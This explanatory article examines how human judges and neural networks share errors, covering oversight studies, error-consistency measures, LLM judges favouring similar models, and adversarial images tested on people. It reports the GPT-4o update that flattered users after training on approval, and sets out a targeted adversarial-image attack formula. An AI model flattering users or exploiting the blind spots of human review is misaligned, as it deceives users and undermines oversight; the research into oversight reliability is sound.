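# Shared failure modes between human judges and neural networks

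## What it means for a person and a model to fail together

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. A shared failure mode is a way that both people and neural networks go wrong. These failures matter in practice because people and networks now check each other. People review the answers, image labels and decisions that networks produce, and networks grade the work of people and of other networks. This checking relies on the two failing for different reasons, or at least on different occasions, because otherwise the second judge mostly repeats the first one's errors.

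*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review could add on 3,957 items drawn from the supervision of AI systems. Some items involved judging whether a software agent's plan was unsafe, others whether a model was lying. Three people judged each item, with their most common answer taken as the human verdict, and Anthropic's Sonnet model judged the same items. The human verdict was right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. On 12.7% the human verdict was right and the model wrong, and these are the only items where human review could have corrected the model. On another 15.5% the model was right and the human verdict wrong, so giving people the final say would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

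Both the person and the model were wrong on the remaining 22% of items. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 13%, the product of the two error rates. People were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those the model missed, where they are needed to correct it.

Nearly equal scores don't show how many errors two judges share. If each judge gets half of 100 questions right, they may share all 50 of their errors or none. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about pairs of language models.

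How people review answers also matters. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, though a different form of help, from Google's Gemini, was associated with a similar drop.

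### How each judge comes by its answers

A human judge is a person who decides whether an answer, image label or decision is right, alone or as a check on a model. A network's judgments depend on its training. An image classifier, for example, takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. It has layers of simple units between input and output, and the connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. In training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, over many pictures, early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

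The labels come from people. ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled pictures. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, reports that about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries checked whether each picture found by image search showed what it was supposed to show.

A language model applies the same machinery to text, learning to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Developers then refine the model, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people say which answers they prefer and training pushes the model towards answers like those. Human judgement therefore shapes the model twice, through the writing it learns from and through the preferences used to refine it.

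An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers or chooses the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early systematic study, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. This is a good reason to use an LLM judge as a cheap substitute for people, but it doesn't show that the judge can serve as a second opinion, because a judge that copied every human mistake would agree with people 100% of the time.

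### Who says what counts as an error

Counting errors requires a ground truth, the answers treated as correct. People usually supply these answers and get some of them wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures that a second team of people had since relabelled. All 66 missed the official label on 1,892 pictures. Of those where the new labelling was clear, 61% had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1% for the whole set.

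Physics benchmarks have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck questions that a leading model had apparently failed and sort the failures into real model errors, grader errors (a right answer marked wrong) and benchmark errors (a defective question or answer key). On three collections of exercises from public sources, only 4 of 152 cases were real model errors. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), experts rechecked several supposed errors by OpenAI's Astra model and found that Astra's answers were correct and their own solutions contained mistakes.

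A faulty answer key distorts the count of shared failures in two ways. If the person and the model are both right and the key is wrong, the item counts as an error by both. If the key contains the same mistake the person makes, the model's correct answer counts as a model error that the person caught. The second distortion is worse because it makes human review look valuable on items where it does harm.

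### Three grades of sharing

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models everyday questions, such as whether soup gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. Both groups do well when the soup is on the stove but often go wrong when it is on a table, where it gets colder because the stove is not under it.

A **joint error** is an item that both the person and the model get wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Suppose the person answers an open-ended question with "warmer", the model answers "thicker", and both are wrong. Because the answers differ, anyone who compares them can see the disagreement and check the item again.

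**The same wrong answer.** Now both write "warmer". Comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake, and a vote between the two confirms it. Goel and colleagues object to error consistency, the usual measure of whether two judges are right and wrong on the same items, because it doesn't separate identical wrong answers from different ones. Two models that are always wrong count as perfectly consistent even if their wrong answers differ. When only two answers are possible, as in the real soup experiment or when a reviewer can only approve or reject, every joint error is the same wrong answer.

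A person and a model can give the same wrong answer for the same reason or for different reasons. Both may answer "warmer" because a lit stove suggests warmth, wherever the soup is, in which case their errors would have a shared cause. Or the person may have misread the question while the model failed for another reason. The difference matters because only a shared cause helps predict the next failure, such as on a question about a pan on the counter.

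Counting shared errors cannot establish that they have a shared cause. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports 38 items in one set of language questions on which all 32 LLM judges contradicted the human answer. If the judges had erred independently, the expected number of such items would be far below one. But the paper notes that errors can also cluster this way just because some items are harder than others. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) explains that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a common strategy, using the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that return identical lists by different steps.

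The evidence on the soup question is better, at least for the models. Studdiford and Lupyan located units inside the networks that respond to particular content, such as soup or stoves, and others that respond to the abstract structure of the situation, then disturbed each kind. The content-sensitive units were disproportionately responsible for the models' resemblance to people. This experiment cannot be done on people, so the evidence about them is indirect. People answer well when the question is reversed (the soup got colder, so where was it?), which suggests that they have the knowledge but the wording misleads them. A second group of 70 people were asked again about questions they had missed, and they tended to repeat their errors, so inattention does not explain much of the failure. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people (90% and 87%, against 71%), but their answers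 followed the human pattern less closely than those of some weaker models.

### The case for difference

The classic evidence that networks fail in their own way comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a label they had chosen. The altered pictures look the same as the originals, but the network labelled them "ostrich". They also showed the reverse with handwritten digits. Heavy random noise made the digits almost unreadable to a person, but the network still got about half of them right. Much smaller changes, designed against that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also misled networks trained on separate examples. Networks therefore share this weakness with one another but apparently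 not with people, although the evidence about people rests on how the pictures look, because the study did not test human observers.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, extend this idea to language models. They argue that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and tend to come with an admission of ignorance, whereas a language model's errors are scattered across topics and stated with full confidence. A model may be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If so, societies' safeguards against human error will often miss machine error, though a human reader should immediately notice errors as absurd as the one about cabbages.

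Later evidence contradicts part of this argument. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and DeepSeek-R1 on 160 puzzles about the likeliest explanation of an event. People scored 82.5% on the puzzles the model got right and 47.8%, below chance, on those it got wrong, so the model's errors were concentrated on puzzles that people also found hard. Confidence is also informative. In the supervision tasks of Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than agreement among the human raters distinguished theirs.

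Models still make strange errors, however. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes word puzzles in which more than 80% of people find words such as "data" and "papa", but models miss them more than 92% of the time. Schneier and Sanders themselves list human-like exceptions, such as models changing their answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls.

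### The case for sameness

Models learn from what people have written and labelled. Random errors in that material tend to cancel out over many examples, but a mistake that people make consistently remains, and in the data it looks like any other regularity.

People and models also face the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Its evidence compares networks only with other networks, so extending the claim to people is an inference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weakens that evidence by showing that larger networks get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Correcting for this removes most of the overall convergence, though networks still agree on which items are close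 neighbours.

A weaker version of the argument requires only that a person and a model find the same inputs difficult, not that they share a picture of reality. Decades ago, software engineers had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions would fail independently, but the failures were not independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), a case study of errors in a satellite catalogue, repeats the theorists' explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone, however separately they work.

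Finally, people grade the models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. For anyone who relies on human review, this is perhaps the most troubling way for people and models to fail together. Training on approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that a human reviewer will miss.

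### When one judge is an independent check on the other

Anyone who sets up a review involving a person and a model has to decide when one counts as an independent check on the other. Strictly, a check is independent if it is as accurate on the items the other judge gets wrong as it is overall. The people in the opening case fell well short of that standard, and so did Sonnet, which was right on about 41% of the items that people missed, compared with 65.3% overall.

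People can improve on a model's judgments even when they are less accurate than it overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a Google DeepMind model fact-check 1,918 sentences. The model was right on 87.7% and the human majority on 80.6%, so letting people overrule the model everywhere would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. Using the human answers for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

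This worked because the model's confidence identified the right sentences, which does not always happen. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human's answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better judge alone. Asking a model where people will struggle is not a reliable substitute. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' judgments of which questions were hard agreed more with one another than with the students' actual results.

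The independence of a human check also depends on the task. In Shi and colleagues' data, people corrected the model relatively often on items about deception, but on items about bias and fairness the model was often right where people were wrong. Anyone relying on the check therefore has to establish its independence for the task at hand, with reviewers seeing exactly what they will see in use.

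## How to measure whether errors coincide

Testing whether a person is an independent check on a model requires giving both the same items and recording which ones each gets wrong. Published accuracy figures are not enough, because they usually come from different items and don't show which ones each judge missed. The result depends heavily on how many people judge each item, how many errors there are to compare, and who wrote the answer key.

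### Setting up the comparison

Both judges need to see the same items with the same information, and neither should see the other's answers first. The order can differ, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling it separately for each person because people tire and make more mistakes near the end of a session. If everyone saw the items in the same order, more of their errors would fall on the same late items, making their judgments look more alike than they are.

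Measuring whether errors coincide requires several people to judge each item, because one person's wrong answer may be a slip, such as pressing the wrong key, rather than a sign that the item is hard. Their answers also show how much people's errors overlap with each other. If a model's errors overlap with a person's by about the same amount, adding the model to a review brings in roughly as much independence as adding a second reviewer.

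*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which tests people and models on physical reasoning about videos, gives one way to compare agreement among people with agreement between people and a model. The method splits the people at random into two halves, takes each half's majority answer, and measures how well the halves agree. It does the same with repeated runs of the model, then compares the model's majority answer with the people's. Repeating the random split a thousand times shows how much the figures vary. The agreement between halves probably understates how reliable people are, because half a panel gives a noisier majority than the full panel used for comparison with the model. Taking a majority also removes individual slips, so if the real review will use one person at a time, the trial should score people one at a time too.

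The items must be hard enough to produce errors. Two independent judges who are each right 98% of the time would both be wrong on an average of only 0.4 items out of 1,000. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for accuracy of around 75%, and not above 90%. This is difficult with strong models. OpenAI's Astra got 98% of the 50 research calculations in *TheoPhysEval* right, which leaves only one error to compare with another judge's.

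### A worked example

Suppose a person and a model judge the same 1,000 items. The person gets 80% right and the model 90%, so the person makes 200 errors and the model 100. If the errors were independent, the person would miss 20% of the items the model missed, giving 20 joint errors. If there are 50 joint errors instead, then the person alone is wrong on 150 items, the model alone is wrong on 50, and both are right on 750.

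| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The person and the model are both right or both wrong on 800 items, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Much of this would happen by chance. Two independent judges with these accuracies would both be right 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.74. Error consistency, or kappa, is the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible:

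kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

Independent errors would produce a kappa of 0. A kappa of 1 means that both judges miss exactly the same items, and a negative kappa means that they tend to miss different ones. Jacob Cohen introduced the formula in 1960 to measure how far two raters assign the same labels. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong. Two competent raters have a high kappa on labels because both are usually right, but that kappa does not measure whether their few errors coincide.

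The error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on errors scored as 1 and correct answers as 0. If one judge is right on 80% of items and the other on 90%, independent errors would coincide on 2% of items. If they actually coincide on 5%, the excess is 0.03. Dividing it by the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.12, gives a correlation of 0.25. When two judges are equally accurate, the error correlation equals kappa. The error correlation also determines a panel's effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information.

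The most useful figure for someone planning a review is in the "Model wrong" column, where the person is wrong on 50 of the model's 100 errors. A reviewer with a 20% error rate might be expected to catch 80 of them, but this one can catch at most 50. Even at a seemingly modest kappa of 0.23, then, more than a third of the expected corrections are lost. In the supervision tasks of Shi and colleagues, where people and Anthropic's Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, kappa works out to about 0.39.

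### Reading kappa with the accuracies beside it

In the worked example, kappa could not have reached 1. The model made only 100 errors, so at least 100 of the person's 200 errors had to fall on items the model got right. If the person had missed every item the model missed, the two would have agreed on 900 items, and kappa would have been (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, about 0.62. The measured 0.23 is therefore more than a third of the highest value possible at these accuracies. The lowest possible value, with no joint errors, is about −0.15.

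Klein and colleagues prove that if exactly one of two judges is perfect, kappa is 0 however the other performs. Kappa is also 0 when two fallible judges make independent errors, but with a perfect judge it means only that one judge made no errors to compare with the other's. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret when it is reported without both judges' accuracies.

Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose one judge copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and works independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. Otherwise, the share depends on who copies whom. The table above is equally consistent with a model that copies the person on 19% of items and a person who copies the model on 33%. The scale is useful even if neither copied the other. When people get exactly half of the items right,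 kappa equals the share that the model copies from them, however accurate the model is, so the ambiguity disappears. In practice, Klein and colleagues aim for human accuracy of about 75%, partly to keep participants motivated, although this makes kappa somewhat harder to interpret.

Kappa also needs a margin of error, usually calculated with the bootstrap. This method draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa. After thousands of such draws, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is reported. For the worked example, that range is roughly 0.16 to 0.30. With 100 items in the same proportions, it would be about 0 to 0.46, which is compatible both with independence and with more overlap than Shi and colleagues' data show.

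### Checking whether the wrong answers match

Goel and colleagues object that kappa treats two wrong answers the same way whether or not they match. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), distinguishes the two cases. They define it for multiple-choice questions, where a language model assigns a probability to every option.

For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two judges assign to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the probability that the judges would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The average of this sum over all questions is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the probability that independent judges would both choose the correct option plus the probability that they would both choose the same wrong option. The second probability is the product of their error rates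 divided by the number of wrong options. CAPA then puts observed and chance agreement into the same formula as kappa.

If the 1,000 items in the example have four options each, and each judge's chosen option is given probability 1, chance agreement becomes 0.72 + 0.02/3, or about 0.727. CAPA is then 0.27 if the person and the model chose the same wrong option in all 50 joint errors, 0.15 if they did so in a third of them, as expected from random choices among three wrong options, and 0.09 if they never did. The last value is above zero because they are both right on the same item more often than chance predicts. Kappa is 0.23 in all three cases, although comparing the judges' answers would reveal every joint error in the last case and none in the first.

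Using probabilities also accounts for the models' confidence, which comparing answers ignores. On a question with two options, a model that splits its probability 49 to 51 and one that splits it 51 to 49 give opposite answers, although they are almost identical. Models at 99 to 1 and 51 to 49 give the same answer, although one is nearly certain and the other is almost undecided. Comparing answers scores the first pair 0 and the second pair 1, while CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.5 for both. However, uncertainty lowers observed agreement, so a model that splits 50 to 50 scores only 0.5 against an exact copy of itself.

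Human judges don't give a probability for each option. A trial with several people per item could use the share who chose each option instead, though that measures disagreement between people rather than one person's doubt. When there are only two possible answers and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as kappa, so it adds nothing for a reviewer who only approves or rejects.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether LLM judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges graded other models' free-text answers without an answer key, and the researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate judges resemble accurate models, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.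 One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a second model becomes a weaker check on the first as errors become harder for people to find.

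### What the image experiments found

Most measurements of error consistency between people and networks come from image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. People rarely misidentify ordinary photographs, so most of the pictures were outlines, silhouettes or "cue-conflict" images, which show one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers ran standard image networks on the same pictures.

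On 1,280 cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people and was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had no higher kappa with people than ResNet-50 did, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Networks of quite different designs missed the same images, and these were mostly not the ones people missed.

Human labels might explain any resemblance between human and network errors. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested eight networks that had learned visual features without labels and used labels only to train a final classification step. People's errors again overlapped with other people's, with a mean kappa of 0.32. The self-supervised networks made errors on the same images as conventional networks, and their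 errors were not noticeably more or less like people's. Labels apparently did not determine which images were hard for that generation of networks.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low kappa values between people and networks at least partly to large differences in accuracy. On silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, which caps kappa at about 0.56. That cap would lower kappa without bringing it close to zero. Klein and colleagues recomputed the results of a later comparison of 52 networks with proper margins of error. People still resembled one another more than networks resembled people, but the ranking of the networks was much less secure because each network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours.

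Networks have since become far more accurate. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and 19 people on six new distortions that are unlikely to occur in training data, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best person, yet kappa between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by using different strategies from people.

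*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest kappa with people that any model could achieve on an established set of 17 image tests. This limit is highest, at 0.67, for a model with 67% accuracy, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that outperforms people will therefore tend to have a lower kappa even if it finds the same images relatively hard.

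Wolff and colleagues also found that blurring the pictures before a model sees them removes much of the gap. On the same tests, people's kappa with one another was 0.43, and that of a strong model, OpenCLIP, with people was 0.28. Blurring raised the model's kappa with people to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. The researchers argue that the blur resembles what the human eye and early visual system pass on when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. If so, some of the earlier difference arose because people and networks were effectively looking at different pictures, and these values do not carry over directly to a reviewer who can study an image for as long as necessary.

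The most recent results come from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, and 30 of these had a lower kappa with people (typically about 0.38) than people had with one another (0.49). The other four, all commercial models whose weights are not public, scored between 0.54 and 0.59, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The margins of error are wide with only 80 images, and individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so the safest conclusion is that these four models' errors overlap with people's about as much as people's errors overlap with one another's. On this task, replacing a second human reviewer with one of these four models would add little independence.

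Neither a model's accuracy nor its family predicts well how much its errors overlap with people's, so the overlap has to be measured for each model and task. CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, came close to the human level of overlap while being about as accurate as people. SigLIP, trained in a similar way, was more accurate than people but shared much less of their error pattern. Results also varied between tasks. A model whose choices resembled people's when picking the odd colour out could show only an unremarkable resemblance when picking the odd object out.

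### Hard items or a shared cause

A kappa above zero may mean only that some items are hard for everyone, the explanation given earlier for separately written programs that failed together. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics for such programs. They defined an input's difficulty as the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it, and assumed that two teams fail independently on any given input. Averaged over all inputs, the rate at which both programs fail is then the square of the mean failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. Unless every input is equally hard, that variance is positive, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent across all inputs.

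Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. This version suits a person and a network better:

joint failure rate = (mean failure rate of A × mean failure rate of B) + covariance of their difficulties

Suppose a person and a model each fail 5% of the time on 90% of items and 60% of the time on the remaining 10%. Each fails on 10.5% of items overall, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on 1.1% of items. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 3.8%. Kappa is about 0.29, close to what Geirhos and colleagues found between people, even though the judges in this example share nothing except which items they find difficult.

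The covariance can also be negative. If the failure rates stay the same but the tenth that is hard for the person is a different tenth from the one that is hard for the model, joint failure drops to 0.8%, which is lower than under independence. This is the argument for choosing a second judge that works by a different method, and why training or hiring it separately is not enough.

Athreya and Malladi show that kappa is a covariance of this kind. It equals twice the covariance between whether the model is right on an item and the share of people who are right on it, divided by one minus chance agreement. Kappa therefore measures how strongly the model tends to be right on the items that more people get right, but it doesn't explain why.

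In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, working separately from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

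Knight and Leveson traced faults of both kinds. Some programmers made the same reasoning mistake. For instance, they compared the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which can give a different result because the computer rounds numbers. Others made unrelated mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same awkward inputs.

To separate the two, researchers can estimate how hard each item is from the results of other people and other models, then compute kappa among items of similar difficulty. In the example with the 5% and 60% failure rates, kappa falls to zero within each group. If it stays clearly above zero in real data, the measured difficulty does not explain all the overlap. The groups have to be narrow, because differences in difficulty within a group also produce overlap. Comparing success rates puzzle by puzzle applies the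 same idea without grouping the items.

When two judges give the same wrong answer, that is further evidence that their errors share a cause. A misleading texture gives both judges a reason to choose the same wrong animal, whereas a blurred photograph gives them no particular reason to do so. The strongest test is to remove the suspected cue and see whether both judges then get the item right.

The cause of a joint error matters for choosing a remedy, but not for estimating how many errors will slip through a review, since a joint error does the same damage whatever caused it. If the items are hard, the remedy is more information or a better-qualified reviewer. If a misleading cue is responsible, a better-qualified reviewer may fall for it too, so it makes more sense to hide or change the cue.

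### When the answer key is wrong

All these calculations need a ground truth, and they are sensitive to mistakes in it. Suppose that in the worked example, the people who wrote the answer key made the same mistake as the person and the model on 20 of the 50 joint errors. Those 20 items would be counted as correct for both, so the measured accuracies would rise to 82% and 92%, the joint errors would fall to 30, and kappa would fall from 0.23 to about 0.13. The calculation would miss the errors that the person, the model and the writers of the key all made, which are the most important to find.

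Suppose instead that the key is wrong on 20 items that both judges got right. The joint errors rise to 70 and kappa to about 0.30. Errors in 2% of the key can thus raise the measured value by almost a third or cut it by about two-fifths, depending on whether the judges share the key's mistakes.

Benchmark audits tend to miss mistakes that the model and the answer key share. Four of the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues examined were so large that the physicists rechecked only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This efficiently finds correct answers that were marked wrong because of the key or the grading program. In one case the program had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, removing flawed questions and correcting the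 grading raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. But this kind of audit cannot find a question on which the model and the key share a mistake, because the model's answer was marked right and so was never rechecked. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right would give an estimate of how often this happens.

*TheoPhysEval* shows that careful design doesn't remove the problem. To avoid errors from an LLM judge, its organisers rewrote the problems to have numerical answers that a program could check. After the final runs, they found that two problems didn't specify a convention, so more than one number was defensible, and they expanded the answer key to accept the alternatives. On several other problems, as noted earlier, Astra was right and the expert's own solution was wrong. Using those solutions as the key would have counted Astra's correct answers as errors that the experts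 had avoided.

Some tasks have no complete answer key. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,191 riddles with reference answers from native speakers in 62 communities. Exact matching against the references missed about 47% of the answers that further grading found correct. Native speakers therefore graded most of the models' answers, and two LLM judges graded most of the rest. To test the grading, a second native speaker regraded about 4,000 answers, and both LLM judges graded the same ones.

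By the usual standard, the LLM judges did as well as people. Kappa was 0.80 between the two native speakers and between 0.79 and 0.81 for an LLM judge and a native speaker. But this is Cohen's original kappa, computed on the verdicts themselves, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes coincide. The two LLM judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each LLM judge also rejected between 25% and 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that native speakers had simply marked correct. One would expect this if both relied too heavily on the reference answer.

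When the two LLM judges disagreed on whether an answer was correct, the native speakers disagreed with each other 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the LLM judges agreed. Disagreement between two inexpensive models can therefore help identify the items whose human labels most need another opinion. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that a label is sound, because they share many errors. Someone building a key for a similar trial would do well to send additional people every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.

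## Testing whether altered images mislead people as well as networks

The silhouettes and mosaics in the image experiments were difficult for both people and networks, but nobody had designed them to fool a particular judge. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, usually an image with a small change. Szegedy and colleagues did not test their altered images on people. If such images do mislead people, a human reviewer offers little protection against an attack on an image classifier. Two later studies by an overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Google, found that the alterations do influence people, though far less than they influence networks.

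### How to build a targeted adversarial image

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, giving the intensity of red, green and blue. An image classifier turns this list into a probability for each possible label. Slightly changing any one number raises or lowers the probability of a given label, and the gradient gives the direction and strength of this effect for every number. An attacker uses the gradient to adjust the picture, leaving the network's weights as training set them.

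In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and repeats one step many times:

new picture = clip(current picture + α × sign(gradient of log P(cat)))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every number moves by the same small amount, α, in whichever direction makes "cat" more probable. The clip then pulls back any number that has moved more than epsilon from its original value. With an epsilon of 2, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Such small changes can reverse the label because a picture 256 pixels square contains almost 200,000 numbers, and the changes all push towards "cat".

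Epsilon is the perturbation size. In these studies it limits the largest change to any single intensity value in the image (the L∞ norm), not the average change. Some papers scale intensities from 0 to 1 and write the limit as a fraction, so 4/255 means 4 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

### Why an image can mislead a network it was not built for

The attack needs a gradient, which nobody can compute for a human brain. Studies of people therefore depend on transfer, the tendency of an image altered to mislead one network to also mislead other networks, even those with a different design.

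An image built to fool a single network is less likely to fool others, because that network's gradient partly reflects its own quirks. Building the image against many networks at once reduces the influence of those quirks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten networks together by raising the geometric mean of their probabilities for the wrong label. If nine networks give "cat" a probability of 90% and the tenth gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is 81% but the geometric mean is only 46%, so the attack gains most by raising the tenth network's probability. A change that moves all ten towards "cat" probably uses features that networks in general associate with cats, and an eleventh network may use them too. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an image that fools five networks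 is more likely to fool a sixth.

The researchers' altered images usually fooled even networks that had not been used to make them. The ten networks used to make them labelled every original picture correctly, because the researchers had discarded the others, and every altered picture wrongly. Two networks outside that group labelled 96–100% of the originals correctly, but only 6–17% of the altered versions. One of the two had been trained partly on adversarial examples.

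The researchers also placed a simulated retina in front of each network, which blurred the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the human eye does. Without this blurring, the attack might have relied on fine detail near the edges that a person looking at the centre of the picture could not see.

### The 2018 experiment: a glimpse of each picture

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on three choices: dog or cat, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. Each person looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, then saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns in quick succession. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the visual system's processing of the picture. The person then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons.

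People with plenty of time almost never mistake a clear photograph of a dog for a cat, so a weak effect of altering the image would not show up in their answers. When they see the image only briefly, they make enough errors for small differences to appear. A brief view also leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, so human vision works more like a network that processes each picture in a single pass.

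The perturbations had an epsilon of 32, meaning they could change each pixel value by up to an eighth of the full range, which was enough to notice on the screen. The experiment compared the altered pictures with the clean originals to measure how many mistakes came from brief viewing alone. Any noise might also make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so a third set used the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It has almost no effect on networks, and the two held-out networks correctly classified 85–95% of these pictures.

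People might make more errors on the perturbed images than on the flipped controls only because the perturbation damages the dog in the picture, without suggesting a cat. The "false" condition avoids this ambiguity because both available answers are wrong. For example, a person might see an aeroplane, altered towards either "dog" or "cat" with an epsilon of 40, and have to choose between dog and cat. Damage to the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either animal, so if people lean towards the targeted one, the perturbation must carry some information about it.

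People chose the targeted answer significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It showed in people's quicker answers but was not significant in their slowest ones.

When the correct answer was available, most people did worse on the altered pictures:

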